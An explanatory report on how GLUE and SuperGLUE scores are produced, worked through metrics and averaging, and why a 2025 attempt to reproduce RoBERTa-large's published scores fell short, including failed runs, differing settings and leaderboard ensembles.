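# Reproducing Reported State-of-the-Art Scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE

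## The GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks and how a score is produced

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a collection of nine tasks that test how well a model handles the meaning of written English. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it from existing natural language processing (NLP) datasets and opened a website that ranks models by their average score. A year later the best models had overtaken the human scores on GLUE, and Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) released SuperGLUE, which has eight harder tasks and follows the same plan. For some years, a high rank on either one was the usual evidence that a new language model was better than the last.

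People who repeat the published experiment with such a model often get a different score. The gap can be a fraction of a point or twenty points. Finding the cause requires some understanding of how the score is calculated, from a single test item to the final average.

### The tasks

In most of the tasks, a model assigns a label to a sentence or a pair of texts. Each task has labelled training examples and a smaller labelled development set, which researchers keep out of training and use to check the model. Each also has a test set, whose labels the organisers keep private.

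| Benchmark | Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples | Development examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,551 | 1,043 | Matthews correlation |
| GLUE | SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,349 | 872 | Accuracy |
| GLUE | MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,668 | 408 | Accuracy and F1 |
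| GLUE | QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 363,846 | 40,430 | Accuracy and F1 |
| GLUE | STS-B | How similar are two sentences, as a graded score? | 5,749 | 1,500 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| GLUE | MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 392,702 | 9,815 matched, 9,832 mismatched | Accuracy on each part |
| GLUE | QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 104,743 | 5,463 | Accuracy |
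| GLUE | RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2,490 | 277 | Accuracy |
| GLUE | WNLI | Does a sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | 635 | 71 | Accuracy |
| SuperGLUE | BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | 9,427 | 3,270 | Accuracy |
| SuperGLUE | CB | Does a text entail a clause inside it, contradict it, or neither? | 250 | 56 | Accuracy and F1 |
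| SuperGLUE | COPA | Which of two alternatives is the cause (or effect) of an event? | 400 | 100 | Accuracy |
| SuperGLUE | MultiRC | Which of the listed answers to a question are true? | 27,243 | 4,848 | F1 and exact match |
| SuperGLUE | ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a statement about a news article? | 100,730 | 10,000 | F1 and exact match |
| SuperGLUE | RTE | The same task and data as in GLUE | 2,490 | 277 | Accuracy |
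| SuperGLUE | WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | 5,428 | 638 | Accuracy |
| SuperGLUE | WSC | Does this pronoun refer to this noun? | 554 | 104 | Accuracy |

The sizes are exact counts from two dataset pages, *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)* and *SuperGLUE*, on the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts ready-to-use copies of the data. For SuperGLUE, the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has the same counts. Wang and colleagues' SuperGLUE table is slightly off in places, with 57 development examples for CB, 278 for RTE, and a round 6,000 training examples for WiC. The MultiRC counts above are of answer options, and each question has several.

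RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) comes up often in this report because it is small and its scores vary a lot. One of its training items pairs the headline "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." with the sentence "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." The correct label is "not entailment". The headline contains all seven words of the second sentence in the same order, so a model that only looks for shared words will get it wrong.

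### Fine-tuning, step by step

Nearly everyone who works on these tasks follows some version of the procedure in *BERT* (2018), by Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google. BERT is a language model pretrained on books and the English Wikipedia, chiefly by predicting hidden words. Pretraining doesn't give the model a way to answer "entailment" or "not entailment". It learns to do this through fine-tuning, which is further training on the labelled examples of one task.

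The program joins the two sentences of an RTE item into one sequence, with a special marker at the start and another between them. BERT converts each position in the sequence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector at the opening marker, called *C*, represents the whole pair. In BERT-large, the larger version of the model, *C* has 1,024 entries.

The researcher then adds a new output layer, a grid of weights *W* with one row for each possible label. Multiplying *C* by *W* gives one raw score per label, and a function called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one:

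$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

For RTE, the new layer has 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 weights, compared with about 340 million in the pretrained model. The new weights start at random values, so before training the answers are no better than guessing.

Training goes through the examples in batches, of 32 in the BERT experiments. For each batch, the program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. The learning rate sets the size of the change. In full fine-tuning, all the weights can change, both the pretrained ones and those in the new layer. One pass over the training data is an epoch, and Devlin and colleagues used three for every GLUE task. Three epochs take 234 updates on RTE (78 per epoch) and almost 37,000 on MNLI. The new layer therefore gets much less training on RTE, which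 helps explain why the small tasks are the troublesome ones.

Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs are hyperparameters, settings that the researcher chooses. Devlin and colleagues tried four learning rates on each task (0.00005, 0.00004, 0.00003 and 0.00002) and kept whichever did best on the development set. They also found that BERT-large sometimes trained badly on small datasets, so they ran the fine-tuning several times, each time with new random weights in the output layer and a new order of examples, and kept the model with the best development score. The random seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and a run is one complete fine-tuning from start to score. Many training scripts also save the weights at intervals during a run, as checkpoints, and keep the checkpoint that scores highest on the development set.

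For each example whose label it has not seen, the chosen model outputs the label with the highest probability. The researcher repeats this whole process for every task, starting each time from the same pretrained weights, so the GLUE score of "BERT-large" comes from several separately fine-tuned models. Some SuperGLUE tasks need a different output layer. For COPA, for example, the model scores each of the two alternatives, and the one with the higher score is the prediction. Leaderboard entries often also use task-specific changes and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models.

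The phrase "the BERT procedure" can cover different training settings. Wang and colleagues state that their SuperGLUE baseline follows it, but they give a learning rate of 0.00001 and up to ten epochs. Devlin and colleagues used neither setting for GLUE.

### The test server and the development set

To get an official score, a researcher runs the finished models on the unlabelled test data and uploads the predictions to the benchmark's website. The server compares the predictions with the private labels and returns a score for each task and an average. The organisers do not receive the models or check how they were produced.

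The test labels have to stay private because anyone who could score against them freely would end up tuning to them. A hundred variants of a model will differ somewhat by luck alone, and the luckiest will look like progress. Wang and colleagues therefore limited GLUE users to two submissions a day. SuperGLUE allows two a day and six a month, and its rules forbid any use of the unlabelled test examples while building a system. However, only four of GLUE's nine test sets (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) have labels that had never been made public.

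Devlin and colleagues made a single submission for each of their two models. Few papers can get test scores for all their experiments this way. Four learning rates with five seeds each make twenty runs on one task, and a paper that compares ten variants of a method needs two hundred. Six submissions a month are too few for that. *On Losses for Modern Language Models* (2020), a comparison of pretraining methods, gives the private test set and the number of experiments as its reasons for reporting most results on the development set. For each task, it took the best of three runs, one per learning rate.

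Most published GLUE numbers are development scores, so the same examples are used both to choose the model and to report its performance. The development and test sets also contain different material. The difference is especially large on WNLI, where the development set reuses sentences from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorises its training data gets them wrong. One of the GLUE baselines got 9.9 percent of the development set right, far worse than chance. On the test set, a model can score 65.1 by always giving the most common answer, and for a long time no entry on the leaderboard did better. SuperGLUE's WSC removed the shared sentences, but according to TensorFlow's catalogue, its development items are deliberately ambiguous, while its test items come from a different source and have little or no ambiguity.

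### Accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation

Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of sentences, 70 of which are true paraphrases.

| | Model answers "paraphrase" | Model answers "not a paraphrase" |
|---|---|---|
| True paraphrase | 63 true positives (TP) | 7 false negatives (FN) |
| Not a paraphrase | 18 false positives (FP) | 12 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} = \frac{63+12}{100} = 0.750$$

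F1 combines precision (how many of the model's positive answers are right, here 63 of 81) with recall (how many of the true positives it finds, here 63 of 70). It is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{126}{151} = 0.834$$

Matthews correlation uses all four cells:

$$MCC = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{756-126}{\sqrt{81 \cdot 70 \cdot 30 \cdot 19}} = 0.350$$

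It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. Papers multiply all three metrics by 100, so this set of answers scores 75.0, 83.4 or 35.0, depending on the metric.

A program that always answers "paraphrase" would have an accuracy of 70.0, a Matthews correlation of 0, and an F1 of 82.4, only one point below the real model's 83.4. F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. With "not a paraphrase" as the positive label, the real model's F1 falls to 49.0. Papers do not all use the same metric for the same task, so anyone comparing two scores has to know which metric each one uses.

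A few tasks need other metrics. STS-B has graded scores instead of labels, so GLUE uses Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between predictions and human ratings is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which measures how well their rank orders agree. CB has three labels, and its F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for each. In MultiRC, F1 is computed over all the answer options, while exact match counts a question as right only if the model judges every option correctly. Exact match is much harsher, and the human estimate for MultiRC is 81.8 in F1 but 51.9 in exact match.

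### From task scores to one number

Both benchmarks score a model by averaging its task scores with equal weight. If a task has two metrics, the server averages those first. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) lists BERT-large's full GLUE results, which illustrate the calculation. MRPC has an accuracy of 85.4 and an F1 of 89.3, so its task score is 87.35. Averaging in the same way gives 87.05 for STS-B, 80.7 for QQP and 86.3 for MNLI. The other five tasks have one score each: 60.5 for CoLA, 94.9 for SST-2, 92.7 for QNLI, 70.1 for RTE and 65.1 for WNLI. The nine task scores add up to 724.7, and dividing by nine gives BERT-large's official GLUE score of 80.5.

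But the results table in *BERT* gives 82.1 for the same model. The paper leaves WNLI, which it calls problematic, out of its average. That explains only part of the difference, since dropping WNLI from the official average would give 82.45. The result is exactly 82.1 if one also uses a single metric for each of MRPC, QQP and STS-B and counts the two halves of MNLI as separate tasks. These scoring choices raise the headline score by 1.6 points with the same model and predictions.

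Equal weights also give small tasks a lot of influence. WNLI has 146 test examples and QQP has 390,965, yet each makes up a ninth of the GLUE score. Several development sets are smaller than the corresponding test sets. RTE's has 277 examples, so a single answer changes accuracy by 0.36 points. A single answer changes accuracy by a full point in COPA, 1.4 points in WNLI, and 1.8 in CB, but by only a hundredth of a point on the matched half of MNLI.

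Because the RTE development set has 277 sentence pairs, a single run can score 70.4 (195 correct) or 70.8 (196 correct), but nothing in between. A paper that reports 70.6 must have averaged several runs or used different data. An improvement of one point is about three sentence pairs. If we treat the 277 pairs as a random sample, a model with 70 percent accuracy has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 277), or about 2.8 points, before accounting for differences in seeds or settings.

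### Human baselines and the leaderboards

The human score on GLUE is 87.1. For each task, Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then had five of them label each of 500 test examples (145 for WNLI) and took the majority answer. They rightly call the result a conservative estimate. On CoLA the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while five expert annotators in an earlier study scored 71.3. On QQP their F1 was only 59.5, against 72.1 for BERT, probably because nobody could infer Quora's labelling habits from 20 examples, whereas BERT was trained on 364,000. On the test examples where all five workers agreed, the human average rises to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5.

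Models quickly passed the human estimate of 87.1 on GLUE. The best score was 83.9 on 24 May 2019 and 88.4 in early July. SuperGLUE was meant to restore a gap between models and humans, and at its release the strongest BERT baseline scored 71.5 against a human estimate of 89.8. Models stayed below that estimate until January 2021, when Microsoft announced that DeBERTa had reached 89.9 and an ensemble of DeBERTa models 90.3. A lead of 0.1 over the human estimate is about what one WSC test question contributes to the average. By 8 October 2022 the top three entries had scores of 91.3, 91.2 and 90.9, and the human baseline had fallen to eighth place, according to *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), a report on the leading entry, Vega v2.

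Competition for first place mostly ended there. In 2025 and 2026, researchers use the tasks mainly to compare fine-tuning methods and encoders, which are models like BERT that read a whole text at once and output a label. A typical question is whether parameter-efficient tuning, which changes only a small share of the weights or adds a few new ones, can match full fine-tuning. Other papers use GLUE to test a change in a model's design. *Symmetric Dot-Product Attention for Efficient Training of BERT Language Models* (2024) tested a modified version of BERT's attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. It trained for five epochs at a low learning rate, partly to reduce "the risk of lucky seeding". In such comparisons, the absolute score matters less than the difference between two methods, and that difference can easily be smaller than the effects of seed, metric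 and averaging.

### What it can mean to reproduce a score

Papers use the word "reproduce" for several different things. The most modest is rerunning the original authors' code on the same data and from the same pretrained weights. If the result differs, the likely causes are the random seed, the hardware, a newer version of a software library, or a setting that the authors used but left out of the released script.

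Reimplementing the experiment from the paper is harder, because someone has to write a new program from the published description and fill in whatever it omits. A gap between the new score and the reported one may then come from an error in the new program or from a detail that seemed too obvious to include in the paper, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

A second team can also test a paper's conclusion instead of its exact score. Devlin and colleagues concluded that BERT-large does better than the smaller BERT-base, especially on tasks with little training data, and reported RTE scores of 70.1 and 66.4. If a second team gets 68 and 64, it has missed both scores, but the conclusion still holds. Conversely, a rerun may match a reported score to the decimal while the claim behind it fails, for example because the authors tuned their own method carefully but ran the baseline,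 the older method they compared it with, on default settings.

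## An attempt to reproduce RoBERTa's published scores

RoBERTa began as a replication study. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook AI retrained BERT under a range of settings and concluded that Google had stopped training the original too early. Their large model has the same architecture as BERT-large, but they trained it on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and in much larger batches. It scored 86.6 on the RTE development set, against 70.4 for BERT-large. Facebook AI released the weights with fairseq, its training software. The *RoBERTa* page in the fairseq repository lists the model's development-set scores on most of the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks.

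In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds…*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) tried to match RoBERTa's published scores to check that their set-up worked. Their main aim was to measure how much a score changes when only the random seed changes. They fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task (42, 52, 62, 72 and 82). They used the original weights and data, but ran run_glue.py, a script from Hugging Face's Transformers library, instead of the original code.

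### Results on GLUE

| Task | Metric | Reported | Reproduced | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Accuracy | 90.9 | 91.2 | 90.34 | 0.93 |
| QNLI | Accuracy | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.53 | 0.16 |
| QQP | Accuracy | 92.2 | 92.1 | 92.02 | 0.07 |
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 96.4 | 96.9 | 95.73 | 0.71 |
| RTE | Accuracy | 86.6 | 84.8 | 84.04 | 0.47 |
| CoLA | Matthews correlation | 68.0 | 65.3 | 64.51 | 0.64 |
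| STS-B | Pearson correlation | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.19 | 0.30 |

On five of the seven tasks, the reproduced score is within half a point of the reported one, and on three of those it is higher. The reproduced scores are 1.8 points lower than reported on RTE and 2.7 points lower on CoLA.

The RTE gap amounts to five of the 277 sentence pairs in the development set, since 86.6 means 240 correct answers and 84.8 means 235. The five-seed mean is 232.8 correct answers, about seven short of 240. Both teams scored their models on the same pairs, so the choice of examples can't explain the gap.

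Zhou and colleagues say they could not match the scores exactly because the scripts differed and the original authors did not report some settings. The second reason is hard to accept for GLUE. The fairseq repository's instructions, *Finetuning RoBERTa on GLUE tasks*, give a complete command for RTE and the main settings for seven other tasks, but Zhou and colleagues mostly used different settings.

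| Task | Learning rate, fairseq | Learning rate, Zhou and colleagues | Batch size, fairseq | Batch size, Zhou and colleagues | Epochs, fairseq | Epochs, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| QNLI | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| QQP | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| SST-2 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| RTE | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
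| CoLA | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| STS-B | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 16 | 32 | 10 | 3 |

Even the batch sizes are ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues combined two batches of 10 before each update, which makes 20 examples per update. They also used two GPUs, so the total is 40 if each GPU processed its own batches of 10.

The fairseq command also includes a warm-up, which raises the learning rate from zero over the first 6 percent of updates, and a weight decay of 0.1, which pulls the weights towards zero. Zhou and colleagues list neither, and they left unlisted settings at Hugging Face's defaults, which are zero for both.

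These differences don't closely match the gaps in the scores. MRPC, QNLI, SST-2 and STS-B all ran at twice fairseq's learning rate and matched the published scores, while CoLA ran at fairseq's rate and had the largest shortfall. The details seem to matter little on a big task like QQP. Fairseq's instructions for QQP set a warm-up of 28,318 updates out of 113,272, or 25 percent, whereas the RoBERTa paper has 6 percent for every task. Zhou and colleagues still came within 0.1 of the published QQP score.

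### A median against a single run

The reported and reproduced scores were also obtained differently. For each GLUE task, Liu and colleagues searched over two batch sizes and three learning rates, stopping each run early according to its development score. They compared combinations by their median score over five seeds and reported the median for the best one. A full search of the six combinations would take 30 runs per task.

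The reproduced scores appear to be single runs. The settings table in Zhou and colleagues' paper lists one seed per task: 42 for MRPC, QQP and STS-B, 52 for SST-2 and RTE, and 72 for QNLI and CoLA. Each of the seven reproduced scores is above the five-seed mean for its task. With randomly picked seeds, that would happen about once in 128 tries, so these are probably the best or nearly the best runs.

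The five-seed mean is therefore the fairer comparison with the reported median. Using it widens the gap to 2.6 points on RTE and 3.5 on CoLA, while the other five tasks stay within 0.7 points of their reported scores.

The reported RTE score may also have been lucky. Liu and colleagues list RTE scores for four versions of RoBERTa-large, each with more pretraining than the one before: 84.5, 82.7, 83.3 and 86.6. The last step, from 300,000 to 500,000 pretraining updates, raised RTE by 3.3 points but no other GLUE task by more than 0.6. Some of that jump is probably chance, and 84.8 is an ordinary score for these models.

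### Results on SuperGLUE

On SuperGLUE, the five-seed means are much further from the reported scores. The table includes the new means from Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), a revised version of Zhou and colleagues' paper that has the same title and uses ten seeds per task. It came out at a conference in December 2025.

| Task | Reported | Mean of five seeds | Standard deviation | Mean of ten seeds | Standard deviation |
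|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 86.9 | 85.05 | 0.24 | 83.05 | 7.35 |
| CB | 98.2 | 98.8 | 1.1 | 94.64 | 3.95 |
| RTE | 89.5 | 69.6 | 18.22 | 72.89 | 16.67 |
| MultiRC | 85.7 | 79.01 | 12.21 | 76.46 | 13.30 |
| WiC | 75.6 | 68.4 | 2.83 | 68.57 | 2.77 |
| COPA | 94.0 | 73.2 | 12.83 | 73.00 | 16.83 |

Both versions of the paper call the spread "variance", but their formula gives the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared deviation. The reported 18.22 on RTE therefore means that runs typically differ from the mean by 18 points, whereas a variance of 18.22 would mean a typical difference of about 4 points.

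A spread of 18 points is far too wide for five ordinary runs. Two failed runs, scoring no better than always giving the most common answer, would produce about that spread. Two runs at 50 and three at 82.7 have a mean of 69.6 and a standard deviation of 17.9.

One of the five MultiRC runs appears to have failed. The average recall (the share of true answers that the model finds) is 68.24, with a standard deviation of 38.17. One run with a recall of zero and four at about 85 would produce almost exactly these figures. A model with zero recall has answered "false" every time, so its accuracy would be about 57, and the accuracy of the other four runs would average about 84.5.

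Without the failed runs, MultiRC is only about a point below the reported 85.7, although the two scores may not use the same metric. Zhou and colleagues used accuracy instead of the official F1 and exact match, and the repository doesn't specify its metric. RTE is still almost seven points short, so the failed runs account for most of its 20-point gap but not all of it.

BoolQ shows how a failed run can go unnoticed when only a few seeds are used. Its standard deviation was 0.24 with five seeds and 7.35 with ten. A single run at about 62, the score for always answering "yes", would be enough to cause this increase if the other nine scored about 85.4.

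This doesn't explain the gap on WiC. The mean there is seven points below the reported score, but the runs are fairly close together, with a standard deviation of under three points in both versions, so nearly all of them must have scored below the reported figure.

The complaint about missing settings is more convincing here, because fairseq's fine-tuning page covers RTE but none of the other five tasks, so Zhou and colleagues had to find their own settings. They also had to adapt the data, since run_glue.py doesn't handle multiple-choice tasks like COPA. They joined each alternative to the premise and the question to form a separate text. Facebook AI may have worded its inputs differently.

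The tasks with the widest spreads in the five-seed study (RTE, MultiRC and COPA) all used learning rates of 0.00002 or 0.00003, while BoolQ and WiC used 0.00001. High learning rates are a plausible cause of failed runs, but CB used 0.00002 without apparent problems, and fairseq also uses 0.00002 for RTE, with a warm-up.

### Checking the numbers against each other

It isn't entirely clear which examples Zhou and colleagues used to score their SuperGLUE models. According to the caption of their comparison table, they trained on the training set and used the development set for both validation and testing. But their data table lists a "dev" set of 50 examples and a "test" set of 57 for CB, whose official development set has 56 examples, though the SuperGLUE paper lists 57. The "test" sets listed for BoolQ, RTE and WiC are also the same size as the official development sets.

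The 50 examples are a fifth of CB's 250 training examples, and the "dev" sets for BoolQ and RTE are also a fifth of the listed training data. This looks like the common practice of setting aside part of the training data for validation. However, the table still lists all 250 CB examples as training data, so the model may have been scored on examples it trained on.

The CB score of 98.8 percent appears to come from the smaller set of 50 examples. Five runs on that set produce 250 answers, and 247 correct answers give exactly 98.8 percent. Five runs on the official 56 examples produce 280 answers, where 276 correct would give 98.6 percent and 277 would give 98.9, so 98.8 is impossible. The ten-seed mean of 94.64 percent, however, fits the official set, with 530 of 560 answers correct.

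CB is the only SuperGLUE task on which the five-seed mean beat the reported score, and the two scores probably come from different examples. On the official set, the CB mean also falls short, by 3.6 points. The published means for BoolQ, RTE and WiC are consistent with either set.

Another number in the first version can't be right. Zhou and colleagues measured "correct-consistency", the share of examples that two runs both answer correctly. They list 52.33 percent for MRPC, with an average accuracy of 90.34 percent. If each run gets 9.66 percent of the examples wrong, two runs together can miss at most 19.32 percent, so both must be right on at least 80.68 percent.

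Bui and colleagues list 86.79 for MRPC, which is possible. Zhou and colleagues took the erroneous low figure as evidence that predictions on MRPC were unstable despite stable accuracy. The revised version makes this argument about WiC instead.

The revised RTE figures for SuperGLUE have a smaller inconsistency. When two runs disagree on a task with two labels, exactly one of them is right. The average accuracy should therefore equal the correct-consistency plus half the rate of disagreement. For RTE this gives 64.58 + 14.98 = 79.56, but the listed accuracy is 72.89. Both figures are well below the reported 89.5.

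Neither version covers all of GLUE or SuperGLUE. Zhou and colleagues dropped WSC and MNLI because they couldn't replicate the input representation and the model settings, and they mention an unpublished pretrained model. Omitting MNLI is puzzling because the fairseq instructions list its settings and the repository offers a fine-tuned MNLI model for download. Bui and colleagues also dropped STS-B. WNLI and ReCoRD are absent too, so the study can't test an overall GLUE or SuperGLUE score.

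### Two scores for the same RTE task

Because RTE uses the same data in GLUE and SuperGLUE, its two scores should agree, apart from differences caused by settings and seeds. In the five-seed study, they differ by more than 14 points (84.04 in GLUE and 69.6 in SuperGLUE).

Failed runs account for most of this difference, since the three successful SuperGLUE runs seem to have scored about 83. The learning rate was also twice as high in the SuperGLUE version. In the revised study, Bui and colleagues added a second model, Llama3.2-3B, which has about 3.2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trained only about 2.3 million parameters. It averaged 85.92 on the GLUE version of RTE and 68.66 on the SuperGLUE version, with standard deviations of 3.34 and 2.77. The spread is too small for the low average to come from a few failed runs among good ones, so the two versions must have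 differed in some systematic way, such as in the training settings or how the program prepared the text.

The fairseq repository also lists two RTE scores for RoBERTa-large, 86.6 under GLUE and 89.5 under SuperGLUE, which correspond to 240 and 248 correct answers. Both are described as development-set scores for a single model with single-task fine-tuning. Neither the repository page nor the 2019 paper, which has no SuperGLUE results, explains the difference. A version of *RoBERTa* submitted for anonymous peer review mentions SuperGLUE results in its abstract, so the higher score may come from a separate round of experiments.

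One possible explanation is that fine-tuning on RTE began from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. Liu and colleagues found this helpful for RTE and used it in their submission to the GLUE test server. The phrase "single-task fine-tuning" doesn't rule it out, because Liu and colleagues described that submission the same way. But there is no direct evidence that they did this for the SuperGLUE score. They may have searched over more settings, or reported the best run instead of the median.

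RoBERTa-large therefore has two published RTE scores to reproduce, which differ by eight correctly classified sentence pairs. Zhou and colleagues' reproduced GLUE score of 84.8 is five pairs below the lower score and thirteen below the higher one.

### Other attempts to match RoBERTa

Other people have also had trouble reproducing RoBERTa's scores. In the Hugging Face discussion *Replicating RoBERTa-base GLUE results*, the user marklee asked for help with the smaller version of the model, having followed the original fairseq configurations without matching the reported scores on RTE, CoLA, STS-B and MRPC. These are the four smallest of the eight GLUE tasks in the repository's results table, and they include both tasks on which Zhou and colleagues fell short.

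The thread doesn't include marklee's scores, so the size of the gaps is unknown. One person replied by tagging Myle Ott, who co-wrote the RoBERTa paper. Another posted settings for LoRA, which is a different method from full fine-tuning. Nobody in the thread found the cause. The settings marklee used may have been meant for a different model, since the example command in the fairseq instructions is for RoBERTa-large and the page has no separate settings for RoBERTa-base.

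Sean, a GitHub user, got even worse results with a set of released scripts for RoBERTa-large, scoring 0 on CoLA and 31.3 on MNLI, which is no better than guessing. Sean then noticed that the CoLA learning rate was 0.0003 in the script and 0.0002 in the accompanying paper, and asked which one to use.

Some reproductions in new software succeed. Pruksachatkun, Yeres and colleagues (2020) tested *jiant*, a toolkit that also contains the official SuperGLUE baselines. With RoBERTa-large they scored 72.2 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, where Liu and colleagues had reported 72.1. They had less success reproducing the benefit of training BERT-large on MNLI before BoolQ. In the published experiment, this extra step had raised the BoolQ score from 78.1 to 82.2. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also got 78.1 without it, but only 80.3 with it, about half the published improvement.

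### Possible causes of the gaps

Training settings are the most likely cause of the failed runs. Repeating the SuperGLUE version of RTE with the same five seeds, while adding fairseq's warm-up, weight decay and optimizer settings one at a time, would test this directly. If the two failed runs then train successfully, the mean should rise to about 83, still six or seven points below the published score. Starting from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI might explain the remaining gap, and running the same script from such a model would show how much it adds.

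The small gaps on the GLUE tasks could simply come from the choice of checkpoint. Liu and colleagues used the development score to decide when to stop each run, whereas run_glue.py by default evaluates the final model. On RTE, this difference could easily change the number of correctly classified sentence pairs by a few. Luck could do the same, and the ten-seed study suggests that it plays a part. Its GLUE means for RTE and CoLA are 85.02 and 65.61, each about a point higher than with five seeds, with standard deviations of 1.48 and 1.32. With ten seeds, the gap on RTE is 1.6 points, hardly more than one standard deviation.

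The first thing to check for WiC is the input format. Each item asks about one word, so the input must identify that word. Zhou and colleagues describe how they prepared the text for COPA and MultiRC, but not for WiC. If the program passed only the two sentences, the model would have had no indication of which word to compare, and scores would have been lower by about the same amount for every seed.

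## How leaderboard entries differ from a single fine-tuned model

The GLUE scores that Zhou and colleagues tried to match came from single fine-tuned models, so an ordinary training script could in principle reach them. RoBERTa also has GLUE scores from the public leaderboard, which such a script could not reproduce because Facebook AI combined several models per task, started fine-tuning from different weights on three tasks, and changed the QNLI task.

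### RoBERTa's two sets of scores

*RoBERTa* has both sets in one table, under separate headings. The procedures behind them differ in almost every step.

| | Development scores | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Models per task | One, with the median of five seeds reported | Five to seven, combined |
| Settings searched | Six combinations | A "slightly wider" range |
| Starting weights | Pretrained RoBERTa-large | The same, but with an MNLI start for RTE, STS-B and MRPC |
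| QNLI | Judge each sentence alone | Rank candidate sentences |
| WNLI | Reformatted data and a ranking loss | Reformatted data and a ranking loss |

Nobody can repeat the wider search from the RoBERTa paper alone. The paper refers readers to its appendix for it, but the appendix lists only the six combinations of the narrow search.

| Task | Single models, development set | Ensembles, test set |
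|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 98.9 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| RTE | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| SST-2 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| MRPC | 90.9 | 92.3 |
| CoLA | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| STS-B | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| WNLI | 91.3 | 89.0 |

An ensemble typically averages its members' probabilities for each label and picks the label with the highest average. Models trained with different seeds make partly different mistakes, so combining them corrects some of those mistakes. If three models were each right 70 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 78.4 percent of the time. Real gains are much smaller, because the members share their pretrained weights and training data and tend to fail on the same items. We can't tell from the table how much RoBERTa gained from ensembling, since the two columns also use different examples. RoBERTa's row on the leaderboard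 required 45 to 63 fine-tuned models, with five to seven for each of nine tasks.

### Ranking the answers in QNLI

In ordinary QNLI, the model classifies each question-sentence pair separately. The ranking version compares the scores of several candidate sentences for the same question and marks only the highest-scoring one as the answer.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to the right sentence and 0.7 to a wrong one. If it classifies each sentence separately with a threshold of 0.5, it accepts both and gets the second item wrong. Ranking the sentences gets both items right. Ranking also helps when the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, where separate classification would reject the right sentence. The right sentence only has to score higher than the wrong one, because ranking uses the fact that exactly one candidate is correct, which a single question and sentence don't reveal.

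The RoBERTa team acknowledged that ranking makes QNLI much simpler and that the result isn't comparable with BERT's, so it used ordinary classification on the development set. The error rate was 5.3 percent there and 1.1 percent on the test set. Ensembling and the wider search may have contributed to the difference, but on MNLI and SST-2 the test scores were at most 0.6 points above the development scores. Ranking therefore probably accounts for most of the 4.2-point difference on QNLI.

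Treating QNLI as a ranking task instead of ordinary classification adds almost half a point to the nine-task GLUE average. RoBERTa took first place with an average of 88.5, ahead of XLNet at 88.4. XLNet, an earlier model, had also used ranking and scored 98.6 on QNLI. With ordinary classification, RoBERTa would probably have come second.

### Reformulating the Winograd tasks

WNLI and SuperGLUE's WSC both come from Winograd schemas. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) defines a schema as two sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguous pronoun that refers to something different in each. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", "he" refers to Jim, but replacing "yelled at" with "comforted" makes it refer to Kevin.

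The RoBERTa team found WNLI's original sentence-pair format hard to work with and switched to SuperGLUE's version of the data, which marks the pronoun and the noun phrase in question. It then used spaCy, a text-analysis library, to find the other noun phrases in the sentence, and trained the model to score the correct phrase above the rest. A margin ranking loss does this. In its basic form, for a correct phrase with score $s_c$ and a wrong one with score $s_w$, the loss is

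$$L = \max(0,\; m - s_c + s_w)$$

The loss is zero if the correct phrase's score leads by at least the margin *m*, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. Computing it requires the correct phrase, so examples that only rule out a phrase can't be used for training. This excluded more than half of WNLI's 635 training examples.

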